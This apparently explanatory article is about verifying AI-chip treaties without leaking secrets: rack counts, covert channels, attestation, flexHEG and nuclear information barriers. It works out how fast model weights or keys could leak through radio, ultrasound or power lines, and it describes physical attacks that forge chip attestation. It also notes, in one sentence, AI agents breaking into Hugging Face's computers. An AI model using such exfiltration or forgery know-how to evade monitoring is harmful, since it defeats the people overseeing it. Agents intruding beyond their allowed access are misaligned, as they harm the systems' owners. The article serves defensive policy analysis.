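Suppose a treaty caps the number of AI chips at each site, and a host has declared 10,000 at one site. Nvidia's recent systems hold 72 chips in a rack about the size of a wardrobe, so the inspectors should find roughly 139 racks. Counting them takes about an hour and confirms the scale of the site, which inspectors could previously only estimate from satellite images. The inspectors also see where the power and cooling lines run. They learn nothing about model weights or customers' data, because the outside of a rack looks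 the same whatever its chips are computing.

A rack could be half empty or full of older chips, so the inspectors open some and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They learn who supplies the host and when it bought the chips. They may also learn about the manufacturer. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. Suppose a chip maker numbers its chips consecutively from 1, and inspectors read the numbers on 100 chips that are a fair sample of its output. If the highest is 990,000, the same method puts total output at

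990,000 × (1 + 1/100) − 1 ≈ 1 million chips.

A manufacturer can prevent this by numbering its chips at random.

The inspectors can't open everything. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives the usual formula for sampling. If a share *p* of the racks hides something, and opening a rack always finds it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

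1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the host has altered 5% of the racks, opening 10 gives a 40% chance of finding one, and opening 60 gives 95%.

A quick look might miss a device hidden inside a component, so MIRI also considers taking racks apart, if necessary in the inspectors' own laboratory. MIRI assumes a rack costs $4 million, so destroying ten would cost $40 million. Racks taken to the laboratory would also leave the site with their drives, which could hold model weights or prompts. The host would want to wipe or remove the drives first, but inspectors need to check for undeclared drives. The two sides could list the drives together and then wipe them.

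Inspectors who trace some of the cables learn how many chips can work on one job and how fast those chips can exchange data, which they need to know if the treaty limits networking. They cannot see the data the cables carry, but they may learn whether a hall is used for training or for serving customers. MIRI estimates that a group of racks serving customers needs only a few gigabits a second of bandwidth to the rest of the site, whereas training can need far more. Thick bundles of fibre between groups therefore suggest training, although operators sometimes link pairs of groups heavily for customer work too. An engineer might also work out from the layout how the developer divides a model across machines, which is closer to a trade secret.

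Finally, the inspectors install cameras to make sure that no chips leave, as Scher and Thiergart propose. A camera pointed at a row of racks can't capture weights either, but it keeps recording after the inspectors have gone. Over several months, it records who services which rack, when the guards change and when new hardware arrives. If a technician's screen is in view, it may also record the settings of a training run. The host should therefore have a say in where each camera points.

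### How long it takes to steal a model

None of these steps gives an inspector the weights. Stealing them requires a connection to the machines and a way to get the data out of the building.

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if the developer stores each weight in a single byte, as many do when running a model. That is 8 × 10¹² bits. A hidden link that carries one megabit a second would need

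8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds,

or about 93 days. The same terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes a little under three hours, and then the thief can carry it out in a pocket. Someone who took out one card a week would move data as fast as a hidden link running nonstop at 13 megabits a second.

A host that wants to protect its weights therefore has to search people as carefully as it monitors cables. Guards will miss some cards that small, so the host also needs to make the cards useless by blocking data ports, encrypting drives and keeping personal electronics out of the halls. These rules must also cover the host's own technicians, who spend far more time alone with the machines than any inspector would.

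A thief might instead send the model's weights out over the site's ordinary network connection. Suppose a data centre sends out ten million answers a day at six kilobytes each, or 60 gigabytes in total, and the host caps outgoing traffic at 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 25 days to extract a terabyte of weights. One who takes a less noticeable gigabyte a day needs nearly three years, by which time the model will probably be out of date. Compressing the weights from one byte each to half a byte would halve these times but make the model somewhat worse. The cap is less useful at a site that sends out video, because it would have to be much higher.

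### Secrets small enough to remember

These delays protect weights because weights are so large. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines smaller secrets, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences that a visitor could overhear or read on a screen. The report finds no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to protect. Its example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

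The table compares several secrets at two leak rates. The slower rate, five kilobits a second, is about the highest that would be acceptable under MIRI's survey. The sizes are illustrative, except those of the weights and the key.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 51 years |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 70 gigabytes | 6.5 days | 3.5 years |
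| 100,000 patient records | 600 megabytes | 80 minutes | 11 days |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 53 minutes |
| 1,000-word description of a method | 6 kilobytes | 0.05 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | under a millisecond | 0.05 seconds |

A leak too slow to threaten the weights could therefore still reveal the training method in seconds. The encryption key matters because a thief could use it to unlock a copy of the weights already stolen in encrypted form. The training method may also be worth more than the weights in the long run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give a rival one working model, whereas a better training method can improve several generations of the rival's own models.

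The main defence for commercial secrets is compartmentalisation, in which each person and each computer system holds only part of the knowledge. In one study, twenty specialists in AI and security rated human spying and staff mistakes as highly feasible routes for attackers of every strength. Compartmentalisation favours inspecting data centres over laboratories, because the researchers who know the methods mostly work outside the data centres and the technician who escorts the inspectors doesn't need to know them. Interviews with researchers, which some verification schemes include, would give up this advantage.

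### Blocking radio, sound and power leaks

A leak does not need a network cable. MIRI collected published experiments on how much data people have sent by other routes:

- Ordinary memory chips have transmitted 300 kilobits a second by radio at point-blank range, and 100 kilobits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete.
- Ultrasound has carried 180 kilobits a second across six metres of air, and 17 megabits a second through six centimetres of steel.
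- Software that varied a processor's power use sent one kilobit a second along a power line. With a hidden modem, the line could carry several megabits.
- Magnetic signals have passed through a metal cage, but at only 40 bits a second.

The physical limit comes from a formula called the Shannon–Hartley theorem. If a channel uses a range of frequencies *B*, measured in hertz, and the signal is *S/N* times as strong as the background noise, it can carry at most

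*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S/N*) bits a second.

A channel with a bandwidth of one gigahertz and a signal as strong as the noise can carry up to one gigabit per second. To limit the same channel to one kilobit per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, either by weakening the signal with metal walls or by raising the noise with a jammer.

MIRI proposes both blocking and masking stray signals around each group of eight racks. A sheet-metal enclosure would block radio and sound, with bent ducts where air and cables pass through. Jammers inside would add random noise, and a sensor given the noise pattern in advance could subtract it to detect any remaining signal. Cooling water would fall through open air at one point, because ultrasound travels well along an unbroken column of water.

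Data leaks through power cables are the hardest to prevent. Filters remove fast signals but let slower ones through, and MIRI calculates that the 64 cables serving eight racks could together leak up to 4.3 megabits a second, enough to transmit a terabyte in about three weeks. Adding noise should cut this to tens of bits a second per cable, or a few kilobits a second in total.

MIRI estimates that parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and destructive inspections. The figures are rough because the survey took only three weeks and nobody has built the design. MIRI says that states would probably want to build a prototype and let people attack it first.

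The survey is also about a different threat. MIRI wanted to stop a cheating host from smuggling data past the inspectors' monitors to run secret jobs. A metal wall blocks signals to a spy outside just as well, but MIRI is optimistic partly because a cheating host loses if inspectors catch it once. An inspecting state that steals weights still has them after the host catches it, and may think they are worth losing the agreement.

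The listening sensors could also expose the host's secrets, because an antenna that can pick up a hidden transmitter may also pick up accidental emissions from legitimate equipment. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed that he could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions, and in 2013 researchers extracted encryption keys from the sound of a running computer. A host that let a rival install such sensors would need to control what they recorded and where the recordings went.

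### Equipment that stays behind

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argues in the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the inspecting side should continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cabling of its own equipment, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds. But its radio and sound sensors would send it only an alarm, and both sides would test the sensors to make sure they sent nothing else.

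An alarm can still carry a message. If someone had rigged a sensor to go off at a chosen second of the day, each alarm would convey

log₂(86,400) ≈ 16 bits.

At one false alarm a day, the 1,000-word description in the table would take eight years to leak, and an encryption key would take 16 days. The host would surely notice so many false alarms. It could also change its keys every week, or pass alarms on only at the start of each hour, which would limit each alarm to fewer than five bits of information.

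Accidental false alarms are a bigger practical difficulty. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, and that inspectors can't tell which from the signal alone. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each disclosing a little more than the last. A faulty sensor could therefore expose records that an honest host would otherwise have kept private.

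Camera recordings could stay on site in a box that both sides have sealed, and inspectors could watch them on their next visit with the host's staff present. The inspectors would then learn of a missing rack weeks late. With a live feed they would find out sooner, but the inspecting side would have a permanent view inside the building and a permanent data connection out of it.

Cankaya thinks malicious equipment would have to send secrets out through the network fibre it was attached to, through a side channel, or with the help of an inspector or guard. His design gives the host a copy of everything the network equipment sends out, so the host can look for anything extra. He suggests guarding against corrupt inspectors by using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

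A team of inspectors from several countries makes it harder to plant a device or copy a drive, because a spy would have to do it in front of colleagues with other loyalties. But it doesn't stop inspectors from remembering what they see. If inspectors from four countries see the same screen, a method shown on it could reach four governments instead of one. Hosts might prefer mixed teams for work on the equipment and very small teams anywhere that inspectors could see or overhear confidential information.

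### Data centres built to keep out spies

Adding protections to an existing building is harder than designing them in. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for protecting sites that run finished models against attack by the most advanced states. These sites would meet Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

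RAND divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that can carry data in only one direction. For example, one end may have only a laser and the other only a light sensor. An intruder who takes over the sending side gets nothing back through the diode. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as designed. A site that serves users must still send answers out, so diodes can't seal it completely.

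According to RAND, builders could start on these sites now with proven technology, but the sites would have limited connectivity, software that rarely changes and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, and calls for detailed designs and prototypes next.

Regular inspections would conflict with the restrictions on entry, but the design's internal divisions might let inspectors enter the halls that hold racks without going near the systems that handle keys or updates. MIRI notes that the SL5 standard also requires X-rays and electrical tests of components. A host could put the inspectors' equipment through the same tests.

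If a defence ministry moved its servers from a shared data centre into a separate building, inspectors could count AI chips in the data centre without walking past the ministry's servers, and a power meter there would not record the ministry's electricity use. Where a new building is impractical, a separate hall with its own entrance and power supply would provide some of the same protection. Neither arrangement helps when the military work is itself a large AI model. Inspectors also need some assurance that the ministry's building contains no AI chips, because it would otherwise be an obvious place for hosts to hide them.

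### Outsiders already inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine material much more sensitive than server racks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised that "embedded evaluators" would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise days later.

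Negotiating the details proved difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One person told Reuters that judging a model's risks can require giving outsiders information the company considers secret. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

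An earlier investigation at OpenAI showed how much outside investigators depend on the host's cooperation. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research went there to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days but needed six, over three visits. They received the more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually received, but said that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

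On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the full list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for a secure on-site workspace and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

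Critics say Apollo's access to OpenAI falls well short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

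OpenAI was thus more willing to share checkpoints and code than its staff's everyday messages. It may have wanted to limit embarrassment or protect employees' privacy. But a company would have the same preference if the secrets easiest to carry away were in its staff's conversations, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest. A treaty inspector who asked only to count chips would need none of this material. However, OpenAI chose these assessors, and a state would have less freedom to choose which inspectors a rival sends.

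Outside examiners also have information to protect. In a pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google can't see the prompts evaluators use to test its model, so it can't prepare the model for them. The same article says that an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028.

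The European Union has gone further and given a public authority the power to demand access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers under the AI Act to require documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it once they no longer need it. A foreign authority can therefore already ask American developers that sell in Europe to show it their code. But the EU is not a military rival of the United States, and the Act exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes.

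### Who should inspect

An agreement between two rivals would probably send each side's officials into the other's buildings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body's inspectors 47% of the time. These bodies also relied on remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

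For a host worried about spying, an international inspectorate has the advantage that its staff don't report to a rival's government. But it relies more on remote monitoring, which leaves more equipment in the building. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international body for an AI treaty with many members, partly because a state under suspicion would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

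Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, covers inspections of suspected sites. An international agency supplies the inspectors, and both the host and the state requesting the inspection must approve the team. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and during that time officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site to stop the host from removing evidence. Moving 139 racks in a day would be difficult, but a card holding the logs or an unapproved model would be very hard to find.

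The draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to report to the agency's council only what is relevant to the treaty. If they followed this, council members would not receive inventories as detailed as those the IAEA's Board received about Iran. The clause is weaker on what happens after a leak. Article X makes it a treaty violation to disclose a whistleblower's identity without authorisation, but does not do the same for trade secrets. A host's right to approve inspectors also lets it reject the most capable ones, as Iran did in 2023.

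Capable inspectors may be difficult to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspector who understands what is on the screens could multiply their salary by joining a company they had inspected, or its competitor, and would take what they remembered with them. The agency could bar inspectors from working for AI developers for two years after they leave. Many training methods would be out of date by then, but the ban might also deter the engineers the agency most needs to hire.

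## Whether both sides can trust the same chip or measuring device

For some checks, a measuring device could replace an inspector, which would remove the risk that the inspector remembers a secret and takes it to a new employer. But both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspecting side fears that the host has rigged it to show compliance.

Arms-control specialists use "certification" for the host's check of a device and "authentication" for the inspecting side's check. Either check gives the side doing it a chance to tamper with the device. Under New START, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with the inspectors present. Between visits, the host kept the equipment in its own building. *Differential fuzz testing to detect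 tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls certification "a prime opportunity for tampering by the host", and says that direct measurements of warheads would probably need stricter authentication because the equipment would be more complex.

### Turning a radiation measurement into a yes or no

Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can show which isotopes a closed container holds and in what proportions. The same measurement can also reveal a warhead's design. In the late 1980s, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began developing an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows inspectors only the answer the parties have agreed to disclose.

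Suppose two countries agree that each container from a dismantling plant must hold more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, which is at least 93% plutonium-239. A barrier could check this.

1. The host places the closed container in a shielded box with gamma-ray and neutron detectors.
2. A computer in the box uses the gamma rays to work out the share of plutonium-239, say 94%, and the neutrons to estimate the mass, say 3.1 kilograms.
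3. It compares both figures with the agreed thresholds.
4. A green light comes on for each test the container passes and a red one for each it fails. The figures themselves never leave the box, and a security circuit disables the system if anyone opens it.

The inspectors learn that the container holds more than 2 kilograms, but not that it holds 3.1. For this to work, the thresholds have to stay fixed. If inspectors could choose a new mass threshold each time, every answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to

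8,000 grams ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 8 grams.

A lump of plutonium that was never in a weapon could also pass these tests. Other barriers therefore compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, sort the gamma rays into 12 bands of energy and calculate

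χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² ÷ *T*ᵢ,

where *T*ᵢ is the template's count in band *i* and *M*ᵢ is the object's count. If the template has 1,000 counts in a band and the object has 1,060, that band adds 60² ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 to the total. The two sides agree beforehand how high the total may go before the object fails. The drawback is that the template is itself a secret, and somebody has to store it.

### What the prototypes achieved

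From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a barrier in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted IAEA inspectors to be able to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Shea (2001) writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered every possible measuring method and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on a barrier that showed inspectors only whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a set threshold.

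Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains that the host country would have to manufacture the device and certify that it couldn't be used for spying. The IAEA would test it with reference samples of plutonium, including some that should pass and some that should fail. But a device with a hidden switch could pass every test and give false answers later. The IAEA couldn't use its normal authentication methods on equipment that handled classified material, and Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

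If the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, the host would have the advantage in a different way. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), American or Russian experts would examine the device using undisclosed methods and might reject it without explaining why or returning it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had done so, mainly because the political will had gone.

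American and Russian laboratories kept working on the prototype until 2010, and their demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials. This addressed the host's side of the problem, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself. At a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said the project had shown that the agency could verify classified material without learning secrets. Shea listed authentication among the issues the project had left unresolved.

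Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. According to a report by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), they first tested it in the field in June 2009, using two jointly designed prototypes at a mock dismantling plant in Norway. The first device detected cobalt-60 as a stand-in for weapons material. A later device measured plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes that device's 2012 trial at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams. The team then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They also wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code close to the processor's own, to learn which was easier to authenticate. They called the barrier "a research tool" and listed obstacles to using it in a real inspection.

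An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010 went badly for the Norwegian inspectors, even though Britain and Norway are allies and neither had any reason to cheat. For security reasons, the hosts didn't give the inspectors plans of the building or explain how the containers were made. Without that information, the inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts might "spoof" a radiation measurement, however well the detector worked. Inspectors of AI data centres could have the same difficulty, because even a perfect log from one cluster of chips wouldn't reveal a second cluster in a part of the building they hadn't seen.

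### Why nobody could rule out a hidden flaw

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years of research no barrier had satisfied both sides at once, and they blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Tests show only how a device behaves on the inputs that somebody tries. A saboteur could add a switch that waits for one particular 64-bit code, and a tester who tried a billion codes a second would need

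2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or 585 years, to try them all.

The inspecting side could instead take the chip apart to look for undeclared circuits. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, say that current techniques can't rule out such circuits among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres across. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, most of them smaller than that.

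Both teams responded by building something simpler. Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and rebuilt the whole circuit. An inspector checking one transistor a second would finish in 71 minutes, but would need about 2,500 years to check an H100. Sabotage also seems unlikely, because nobody in the 1970s had planned to use a home-computer chip for warhead inspections. The prototype could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes, though Kütt and Glaser tested it on a mock warhead with laboratory sources inside.

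Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without digital processors. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed fractions of a second and shows the total on a row of lights. Even that total could reveal something about a warhead, so the host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Its designers acknowledge that somebody could still slip in a bad part at the factory or during shipping, and they haven't worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the power supply.

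Random selection can help here. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices and the inspectors choose one to use and another to dismantle. If the host has secretly rigged five, the chance that the one in use is rigged and the dismantled one is honest is

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%,

and no other number of rigged devices gives the host better odds. If the inspectors dismantle five devices instead of one, the host's best chance falls to 10%. All this assumes that inspectors recognise a rigged device when they take it apart, which is realistic for 500 large parts and unrealistic for an AI chip.

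Simple electronics are also too slow for much of the work in an AI data centre. The Apple IIe could take in at most about 20,000 one-byte readings a second, or 160 kilobits. A single AI chip's network link can carry 400 gigabits a second, 2.5 million times as much. Monitoring that traffic requires modern electronics, which inspectors can't fully examine. A device that only checks whether a hall's power use stayed below an agreed level could be as simple as a warhead barrier, and would probably be the easiest shared device for rivals to accept.

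### How a chip reports on its own software

Some AI chips can already perform remote attestation, which means producing a signed statement of what hardware and software is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the features that Nvidia built into the H100.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
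2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that carries the manufacturer's signature. It also hashes the firmware and settings.
3. The inspecting side sends a random number, so that the host can't answer with an old report.
4. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a report and signs it. The signature traces back to the key from the factory.
5. The inspecting side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against a list of approved versions.

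If everything matches, a genuine chip with approved firmware produced the report after the request arrived. The report doesn't show what the chip computed earlier, or whether the site has other chips.

A trusted execution environment can extend this to the programs that a machine runs. The two sides would write a checking program together, read every line and record the program's hash. The host would then load its secret training records and the program into the protected area. This would act as an information barrier in software, because the program would output only an agreed answer, for example that the run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Attestation would let the inspecting side confirm that the agreed program, and no other, had produced the answer.

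Manufacturers developed these environments to hide a customer's data from the owner of the machine, as when a hospital rents a cloud machine and wants to keep patients' records from the cloud company. In an inspection, the host usually owns both the machine and the secrets, so it doesn't need this protection. The inspectors would need it if they loaded confidential test questions, but they mainly need assurance that the host can't change the checking program or forge the report, even though the host can work on the machine with tools for as long as it likes.

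Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, which signs the certificate and the firmware. Without breaking the cryptography, a manufacturer could certify a counterfeit chip or approve firmware that gives false reports. China would have to rely on Nvidia, which is subject to American law, and the United States would have to rely on Huawei for reports from Huawei's chips.

Large training runs are harder to protect than work on a single chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) states that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Nvidia has since advertised protected links between chips for that generation, Blackwell, but a leading model may train on tens of thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that protected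 environments still need research before a treaty could depend on them. It also cites SGX, Intel's protected environment for ordinary processors, which researchers repeatedly broke with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

### Chips that log their training

Attestation describes a single moment, but checking a cap on training runs means covering months of work. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Firmware on each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and store the hash. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the host for a training transcript that explains them, with the data, settings and saved copies of the weights. A transcript that led to those hashes would show how large the run had been, and a host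 that couldn't produce one would fail the inspection.

Inspectors would need to read very few chips. Suppose a host has 100,000 and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. The chance that a sample of 44 includes at least one of those is

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%.

The transcript is sensitive because it contains information a rival would want. Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and suggested that the two sides check transcripts on a neutral cluster they both trusted. They would still have to trust a shared device, but one small cluster is easier to guard than every chip in a country.

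No chip maker appears to have adopted Shavit's proposal, which left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work. Other researchers had already found ways to forge the records of a related scheme from 2021, proof-of-learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the whole approach at the research stage in April 2026. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so a host that controlled the firmware might be able to alter the figures. Some later designs record the traffic outside the chip instead.

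### A second processor to watch the first

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design that Petrie and colleagues published in 2025 with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. It places a "guarantee processor" between each AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can read everything that goes in or out of the chip. The processor, the chip and the chip's memory sit in a sealed enclosure. If anyone cuts into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

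The guarantee processors on different chips would exchange signed records. Thousands of these processors could together support a claim that a model was trained with less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. They could also enforce rules, for example by blocking very large jobs that lack a licence.

If the device also enforces rules, whoever controls its firmware updates could shut down the host country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that every guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months or else stop its chip from working, so withholding one update could disable the chips. They propose either having a group of states share control of the updates or leaving enforcement out and using the device only to verify claims. They also keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger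 the circuit remotely.

The devices also have to come out of the factory as designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose international staff at the factories and detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

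1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Someone who wanted to train a large forbidden model would need to rig a great many devices. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single rigged device might be enough to extract a model's weights, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1%. Testing a sample of devices would therefore do much more to uphold a limit on training than to protect a developer's weights.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can be built, though "early versions may need to compromise on security". No published work has measured how much the AI chip would slow down if the second processor handled all its traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop features like these, and that the features would take another four years to spread widely. Until then, the parties to an agreement would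 have to register the millions of ordinary AI chips already in use and check them by other means.

### Attacks for less than $1,000

In the autumn of 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks on the protected environments of commercial processors. All three required physical access to the machine.

The cheapest attack, Battering RAM, used about $50 of equipment. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in England used it to defeat protections from Intel and AMD on machines with an older type of memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States, cost less than $1,000 and recovered the key that Intel's SGX uses to sign its attestation reports, also on machines with older memory. In late October, a team with largely the same members announced TEE.fail, which cost about as much as WireTap and worked on current machines, including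 those with Intel's newer TDX protection and AMD's SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's AI chips, because their protected mode depends partly on the main processor. By forging reports from that processor, the researchers could make AI work appear protected when it wasn't, without breaking the Nvidia chip itself.

Intel and AMD replied that these products were not meant to prevent physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Nvidia said that physical controls on access to the machines reduced the risk. These answers are reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, since a cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if it attacked its own clients. But in an inspection, the party that controls the building is the one suspected of cheating. A host that recovered its own attestation key could sign reports with any content it chose. If a rack costs $4 million, as MIRI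 assumed, a $1,000 attack would increase the host's costs by 0.025%.

The demonstrations show that nobody should base a treaty on the protected chips companies sold in 2025, at least where the host can work on its machines unobserved. They don't show that every protected chip must fail.

### Beijing's questions about Nvidia's chips

The host may distrust the chips too. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20 and to provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let H20 sales resume. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to have location tracking, but published no evidence that the H20 had a back door.

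Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors. It had no good way to prove this, for the same reason that the designers of warhead barriers had failed. Chinese authorities reportedly later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Beijing had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but its suspicion also had some basis. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden location trackers in certain shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, not in the chips. Decades earlier the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than a hundred governments.

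The United States is just as wary of Chinese hardware. Starting in December 2027, a law passed in 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. So it is hard to imagine either government accepting a treaty device that the other had designed and made alone, especially a chip that could switch itself off.

### Seals, shared designs and guards

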